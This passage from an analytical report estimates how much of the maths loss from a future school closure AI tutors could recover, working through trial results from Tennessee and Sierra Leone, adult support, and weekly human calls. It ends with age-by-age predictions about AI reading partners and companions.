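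Chatbots also change the help children would have without a new programme. In 2020, a pupil without a tutor might have had a worksheet and a busy parent. Today she may also have ChatGPT, which could explain the worksheet or fill it in for her. Learning losses in a future school closure could therefore be smaller or larger than in 2020.

Forecasters faced a similar problem in 2020, when they had no pandemic data and relied on data from natural disasters and summer holidays. *Projections of adult skills and the effect of COVID-19* describes one such forecast, by Kaffenberger, in which children could eventually lose more than a year of learning after a three-month closure, though good remedial teaching could recover most of it. The losses that Betthäuser and colleagues later measured averaged about a third of a year and had not grown by spring 2022. The two figures are not fully comparable,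 because Kaffenberger forecast long-run losses and the measured losses come mostly from rich countries.

Evidence from earlier disruptions to schooling predicted the kind of harm that pandemic closures would do better than the amount. Betthäuser and colleagues cite research on teacher strikes in Belgium and Argentina, and on schooling in the Second World War, which found that lost learning tends to persist. They also cite studies of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa and the 2005 earthquake in Pakistan, which found that the gap between richer and poorer children can widen. Both patterns appeared during the pandemic, at least at first. Since they have appeared in such different crises, they are likely to appear in the next one too.

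The size of the loss is much less likely to carry over to other crises. An earthquake can destroy a school as well as close it, and a child in a war may be too frightened to concentrate. Lockdown figures would then underestimate the loss, and AI might recover a smaller share of it because some children would have no power or internet. If schools closed because their buildings were unsafe, but parents were at work and friends were free to meet, the effects would be milder. Lockdown figures would then overstate the loneliness caused by the closure, and an AI companion would have more human contact to displace.

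### What the data can still rule out

An imperfect measurement can still put bounds on an effect. If the earlier decline would have either stopped in 2019 or continued at the same speed, the pandemic and its aftermath lowered the scores of Wyckoff's low-scoring eighth-graders by 6.4 to 12 points. That range is wide, but the effect would be zero only if the decline had been about to speed up sharply anyway.

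The evidence contradicts several extreme claims about closures. Teenagers in Sweden did well enough to show that remote teaching does not always do serious harm, while losses in Brazil and the Netherlands rule out the claim that children learn just as well at home. Betthäuser and colleagues still found a substantial loss after excluding studies at serious risk of bias, so poor studies alone do not explain it.

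Even if restrictions caused the whole extra rise in the Scottish figures at the older check, they added a developmental concern for between five and six children in every 100, so most toddlers developed much as they would have otherwise. If more watchful health visitors accounted for half of the rise, restrictions still affected nearly three in every 100, which is too many to dismiss across the whole country.

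Losses look too small when pupils are missing from the data and too large when scores were already falling before the pandemic, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A forecaster can do the calculation with both the smallest and the largest plausible loss and trust the conclusions that hold in both cases.

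## A worked estimate for a future school closure

No published study forecasts how much of the harm from a school closure AI could undo, so this section estimates it by applying simple arithmetic to published results. The researchers who produced those results have not endorsed the estimate. It covers learning, mainly in maths, where test scores measure both the losses from closures and the gains from AI tutors.

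### The formula and a first case

share recovered = (share of children with access × assignment effect of the tutor over the closure) ÷ learning loss

Suppose schools close for a third of a school year, or about 12 weeks, and the average pupil loses 0.14 SD, the figure Betthäuser and colleagues found. Suppose also that four in five pupils can use an AI tutor, and that it works as well as Khanmigo did in Tennessee, where assignment to the tutor raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year.

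A third of that yearly effect is 0.020 to 0.027 SD. Averaged over all pupils, including the fifth without access, the gain is 0.016 to 0.021 SD, or 11 to 15 per cent of the 0.14 SD loss. The average pupil would end the closure about 0.12 SD behind instead of 0.14.

The two-year average in *One Click Away* has a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to 0.13 SD. Even if the Tennessee result carried over perfectly, the share recovered could therefore be anything from nothing to about 25 per cent.

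Access of 80 per cent is an assumption, and it depends on rules as well as devices. *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026) reports that Los Angeles, the second-largest school system in the United States, has barred all its pupils from AI tools for the 2026–27 school year while it reviews its policies. If its schools closed this winter, they could not hand out an AI tutor unless the rule changed. In poorer places, devices and connections are a more basic problem. About 85 million children are out of school or have disrupted lessons because of crises, according to Brookings' *AI in education emergencies should start with supporting teachers* (2026), and many of them share a device or have a weak connection. With 20 per cent access, the same tutor would recover 3 to 4 per cent of the loss.

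### Counting low use only once

The estimate already accounts for pupils who ignore the tutor. Most Tennessee pupils rarely wrote to Khanmigo, but the assignment effect is an average over all the pupils in the chosen grades who had been placed in remedial maths, whether or not they used the tutor or stayed in the sessions. Reducing the estimate further would count low use twice.

In the second year, about 61 per cent of the assigned pupils were in the sessions at any one time, and the average effect was 0.084 SD. Oreopoulos and Low divided the effect by that share to get 0.14 SD for pupils who took part all year. (This equals the average learning loss only by coincidence.) A forecaster can use 0.08 directly or multiply 0.14 by the share of pupils who will take part. Multiplying 0.08 by 61 per cent would adjust for participation twice, wrongly cutting the share recovered from 15 to 9 per cent.

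The 80 per cent for access is separate because the Tennessee results do not account for children without a device. Nearly every pupil assigned to Khanmigo could open it.

### Four answers from two trials

The table repeats the calculation with other results, keeping the loss at 0.14 SD and access at 80 per cent.

| Result used | Gain over the closure for pupils with access | Average gain for all pupils | Share of loss recovered |
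|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, a third of the yearly effect | 0.020 to 0.027 SD | 0.016 to 0.021 SD | 11 to 15% |
| Khanmigo, average effect in one term | 0.040 SD | 0.032 SD | 23% |
| Khanmigo, a third of the yearly effect on participants | 0.047 SD | 0.037 SD | 27% |
| Gemini in Sierra Leone, eight weeks | 0.258 SD | 0.206 SD | 147% |

Even using only the Tennessee trial, the estimate can double depending on which figure we choose. A single term is about as long as this closure, so there is a good case for using the 23 per cent. But in the second year, the single-term gains add up to 0.11 SD, more than the 0.08 SD measured over the whole year. Some of each term's gain may have faded before the next test, or the difference may be chance.

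The Sierra Leone result would more than cancel the loss, although its confidence interval alone runs from recovering 15 per cent of it to recovering 279 per cent. The result is similar for the Nigerian trial of teacher-guided English sessions. The World Bank reported an overall gain of about 0.3 SD, which would recover 171 per cent of the loss.

Hours of use explain most of the roughly tenfold gap between Khanmigo and Gemini. Pupils in Sierra Leone used Gemini for about 15 hours in two months, while a third of the Tennessee pupils' second-year practice comes to less than four hours. The gain per hour differs only by about a factor of two, at 0.016 SD in *Teaching with Gemini* and 0.007 SD in Tennessee.

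Teachers produced those hours, and they also taught the rest of the maths course on the days without Gemini. A school closure removes all of that unless teachers can do it remotely, so 147 per cent is closer to an estimate of what AI could add while teachers are still teaching, not a forecast for children at home. Research on ordinary schools also favours the lower figures. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, reports that a November 2026 review found limited benefits for pupils and clearer ones for teachers, such as time saved.

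### Whether 0.14 SD suits a 12-week closure

The average loss of 0.14 SD comes from closures of many lengths. Betthäuser and colleagues had planned to compare pupils who missed more school with pupils who missed less, but the data on closures were not detailed enough. Applying their average to a 12-week closure therefore requires some support from other evidence.

In *The Longer Students Were Out of School, the Less They Learned*, Patrinos estimates that each week of closure reduced learning by almost 0.01 SD, or about 0.12 SD over 12 weeks. The World Bank reports that European closures averaging 11 weeks were associated with losses of 0.16 SD, which scales to about 0.17 SD for 12 weeks. *Quantifying the Macroeconomic Impact of COVID-19-Related School Closures* uses a rule of thumb, rather than measurement, to estimate a loss of 0.14 SD from a closure lasting a third of a year.

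The first case recovers 13 to 18 per cent of the loss if the loss is 0.12 SD, and 9 to 12 per cent if it is 0.17 SD. Uncertainty about the size of the loss therefore affects the estimate far less than the choice of trial does.

The formula fails where there is little or no loss to recover. If a country managed remote lessons as well as Sweden did for its older pupils, the denominator would be close to zero, and anything useful an AI tutor taught would not be making up for the closure.

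### From the classroom to the kitchen table

The Tennessee figures might underestimate the gains during a closure. The trial compared Khan Academy with Khanmigo to ordinary remedial teaching, and the practice replaced other maths work. At home, children might have no other maths work for it to replace. In Sierra Leone, only around half of children did any educational activity while schools were closed in 2020, according to a national survey that Crawfurd and colleagues cite. Oreopoulos and Low also note that practice software has raised scores most where it replaced especially weak teaching.

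The figures might equally be too high, because children at home have no timetabled session. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from NSSA, a Stanford group that studies tutoring, cites a study of 181,000 pupils with access to a maths program. Only 5 per cent reached the recommended 30 minutes a week, and 41 per cent never logged on. Differences between teachers, schools and districts explained 57 per cent of the variation in use. The brief also reports that human tutoring is about twice as effective during the school day as outside it.

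One way to allow for this is to work from hours of use. The next table applies the Tennessee gain of 0.0072 SD per hour to three levels of adult support. The lowest, five minutes a week, is roughly what Robinson and colleagues found in schools when children used a reading program independently. The middle level, 30 minutes, is the Tennessee pupils' average in weeks when sessions ran. The highest, 90 minutes, is what Google asked of teachers in Sierra Leone. In the last column, the loss grows at a steady rate to 0.42 SD, and use halves after the first 12 weeks.

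| Adult support and weekly use | 12 weeks, 80% access | 12 weeks, 50% access | 36 weeks, 80% access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody organises it (5 minutes) | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| An adult keeps a regular session going (30 minutes) | 25% | 15% | 16% |
| A teacher plans lessons around it (90 minutes) | 74% | 46% | 49% |

The middle row is higher than the first case because it assumes a session every week. Tests, holidays and cancelled sessions brought the Tennessee average down to about 19 minutes a week over the school year.

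Adult support changes the result more than access does. Raising access from 50 to 80 per cent multiplies the share recovered by 1.6, while raising children's use from 5 to 30 minutes a week multiplies it by six. Once most families have a device, a government choosing between buying laptops and paying people to organise sessions should seriously consider paying for the sessions.

The loss and the tutor's effect both grow with time, so a longer closure does not by itself change the share of the loss that the tutor recovers. That share falls in the last column only because children use the tutor less. A forecaster who kept the loss at 0.14 SD for a year-long closure would wrongly conclude that Khanmigo could recover 34 to 46 per cent of it.

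The bottom row is the least reliable because it assumes that a pupil who practises for 18 hours in 12 weeks learns as much in the last hour as in the first. Few Tennessee pupils practised at anything like that rate. The hourly gain is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about twice the figure used. It could be higher for a child at home with no other maths, but doubling it would raise the recovery in the top row to only 8 per cent.

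For a 12-week closure in a rich country, a reasonable central guess is that giving pupils an AI tutor would recover 10 to 15 per cent of the maths loss. There is perhaps a one in six chance that it would recover more than 30 per cent, which would require schools to run daily remote sessions around it or pupils to use newer tutors much more than older ones. There is perhaps a one in four chance that it would recover less than 5 per cent, since many pupils already have a chatbot that can explain a worksheet and the tutor would help only as far as it improves on that.

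### Adding a weekly human call

A government could give families the AI tutor and also have somebody phone each child for 20 minutes a week. The caller could teach maths directly, get the child to use the tutor, or both.

The effect on use may be small. In the trials of the reading programme, working with a human tutor added one to four minutes a week. Four more minutes would raise the share recovered in the top row of the table from 4 to about 7 per cent. A caller who persuaded the family to keep a regular half-hour session would raise it to 25 per cent. Calls can change habits at home by that much. In Bangladesh, they led mothers to teach their children for an extra 22 minutes a day, though those families had opted in to the programme and may have been keener than most.

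Direct teaching could add more. In Botswana, phone calls with texts raised scores by 0.12 SD, but on a short test of basic arithmetic. If only a quarter of that gain showed up in a broad exam, it would be 0.03 SD, and calls to 80 per cent of children would recover 17 per cent of the loss. The quarter is a guess. A supervised AI tutor adds 0.020 to 0.027 SD over a closure this long, so calls would match it if about a fifth of the Botswana gain carried over to a broad exam.

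With the same guess, combining the tutor with calls would recover about 21 per cent if children used the tutor for five minutes a week, compared with 4 per cent for the tutor alone. If the calls also got children to do a half-hour session, the total would be about 42 per cent. Adding the two effects assumes that the caller and the tutor don't teach a child the same things, so the true totals are probably somewhat lower.

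Badly designed calls would not improve learning. Crawfurd and colleagues found that scripted calls in Sierra Leone raised an index of pupils' educational activity by 0.29 SD but left their test scores unchanged. A caller should therefore begin with what the child got wrong that week. An AI tutor would make this easier, because its records could show the caller that a child keeps adding fractions by adding the numerators and the denominators, or has not logged in since Tuesday.

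*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that tutoring by people and AI together can be more beneficial than AI alone, and that early evidence suggests weaker pupils gain more from it. Brookings draws a similar lesson from the pandemic, when live online tutoring did better than digital material that children used without a teacher. According to SCALE, a Stanford research initiative, meta-analyses put the average effect of human tutoring at 0.29 to 0.37 SD. But intensive programmes meet several times a week, and we should not expect a 20-minute call to achieve that much.

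The calls would take a teacher with 25 pupils eight hours and 20 minutes a week. That is a lot during term but manageable when the school is shut, unless the teacher is already giving live lessons all day. The calls also give children in trouble at home weekly contact with their teacher, which is worth having even if their maths does not improve.

Children who had a tutor and well-matched calls would probably (about 80 per cent) score higher on a broad maths exam than children who had only the tutor. A trial could test this by giving every family the tutor and a random half of them the calls as well. Finding no difference in scores would refute the prediction.

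### Why language and friendship have no such number

The formula requires a loss and a gain measured in the same units. For early language, the pandemic studies provide a rough measure of the loss, with about three more babies in every 100 having low communication scores. But the experiments with AI reading partners measured whether children aged three to six understood a story. Nobody knows how many fewer one-year-olds would have low communication scores if they spent a lockdown with a talking toy, and that number can't be estimated from older children's story comprehension.

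Questions from an AI helped children understand a story about as much as an adult's questions did. That comparison covers a single story session and leaves out most of what a toddler practises all day, so it doesn't show that AI could replace nearly all of an adult's contribution.

For friendship, the three available trials give conflicting results. Compared with sitting alone, a chatbot provided nearly all the relief of texting a stranger for 15 minutes, but none of the benefit of texting a fellow student for two weeks, and in the French trial its share of the benefit would be negative. All three trials studied adults outside lockdown. Averaging their results would produce a figure that looks precise but is meaningless.

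The losses are no easier to compare between research on school closures and research on AI companions. German pupils' quality of life fell by 0.107 SD for each week of closure, but no trial has measured how an AI companion affects a child's quality of life. Neither field has an agreed measure of children's practice at settling arguments.

### Predictions by age

The defensible predictions are conditional, and each depends on what the child would have had without the AI. The percentages are judgements of how likely each prediction is to be right, made without a formula.

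| Age | Without the AI, the child has | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | A parent at home, often busy | A talking toy does not reduce the number of children with low communication scores | 85% | Outside assessors find fewer low scores after three months or more with the toy |
| 3 to 6 | Nobody to read with | An AI reading partner improves vocabulary if an adult sets up the sessions | 70% | No gain after eight weeks of regular sessions |
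| 3 to 6 | A parent who reads with them | The same reading partner adds nothing to vocabulary | 65% | Vocabulary grows faster than with the parent alone |
| 7 to 11 | Worksheets, and no adult organising the work | Average use of an AI tutor is below 15 minutes a week by the third month | 80% | Usage records show more, counting every child offered it |
| 12 to 17 | Work that a teacher sets and checks | An AI tutor raises maths scores by 0.02 to 0.10 SD in 12 weeks | 60% | A large trial finds a gain outside that range on a broad exam |
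| 12 to 17 | Live online lessons most of the day | An AI tutor adds less than 0.05 SD in maths | 75% | A large trial finds a bigger gain on a broad exam |
| 8 to 17 | Friends to message | An AI companion does not reduce loneliness after a month | 75% | A randomised trial with children finds that it does |
| 12 to 17 | Nobody to message | A companion relieves loneliness during a chat, but not after a month | 55% | Loneliness is lower after a month than in similar teenagers without one |

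The prediction for 7- to 11-year-olds is about minutes of use because a change in their scores would be so hard to detect. Recovering a tenth of the loss would raise the average score by 0.014 SD, and detecting that would take a trial with tens of thousands of pupils. Researchers could check the prediction about minutes against usage records within weeks.

The prediction is most certain for babies because they can't ask a toy questions. It does not cover products that prompt parents to respond more, which might well help.

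An AI companion should help a three- to six-year-old whose nursery has shut and whose parents work through the day, provided that somebody starts the session. The same companion could harm a child of that age whose father already reads to her every evening, if he leaves her with it and answers emails instead of reading.

For a teenager with nobody to message, the chance that an AI companion would bring lasting relief from loneliness is close to even. Surveys of lonely adults conflict, and the two-week trial with the chatbot Sam studied students who could meet people every day. Neither is much of a guide to a 14-year-old who moved to a new town the week before schools closed. If a trial did find lasting relief, the next step would be to check whether these teenagers made friends as quickly as others once school reopened.
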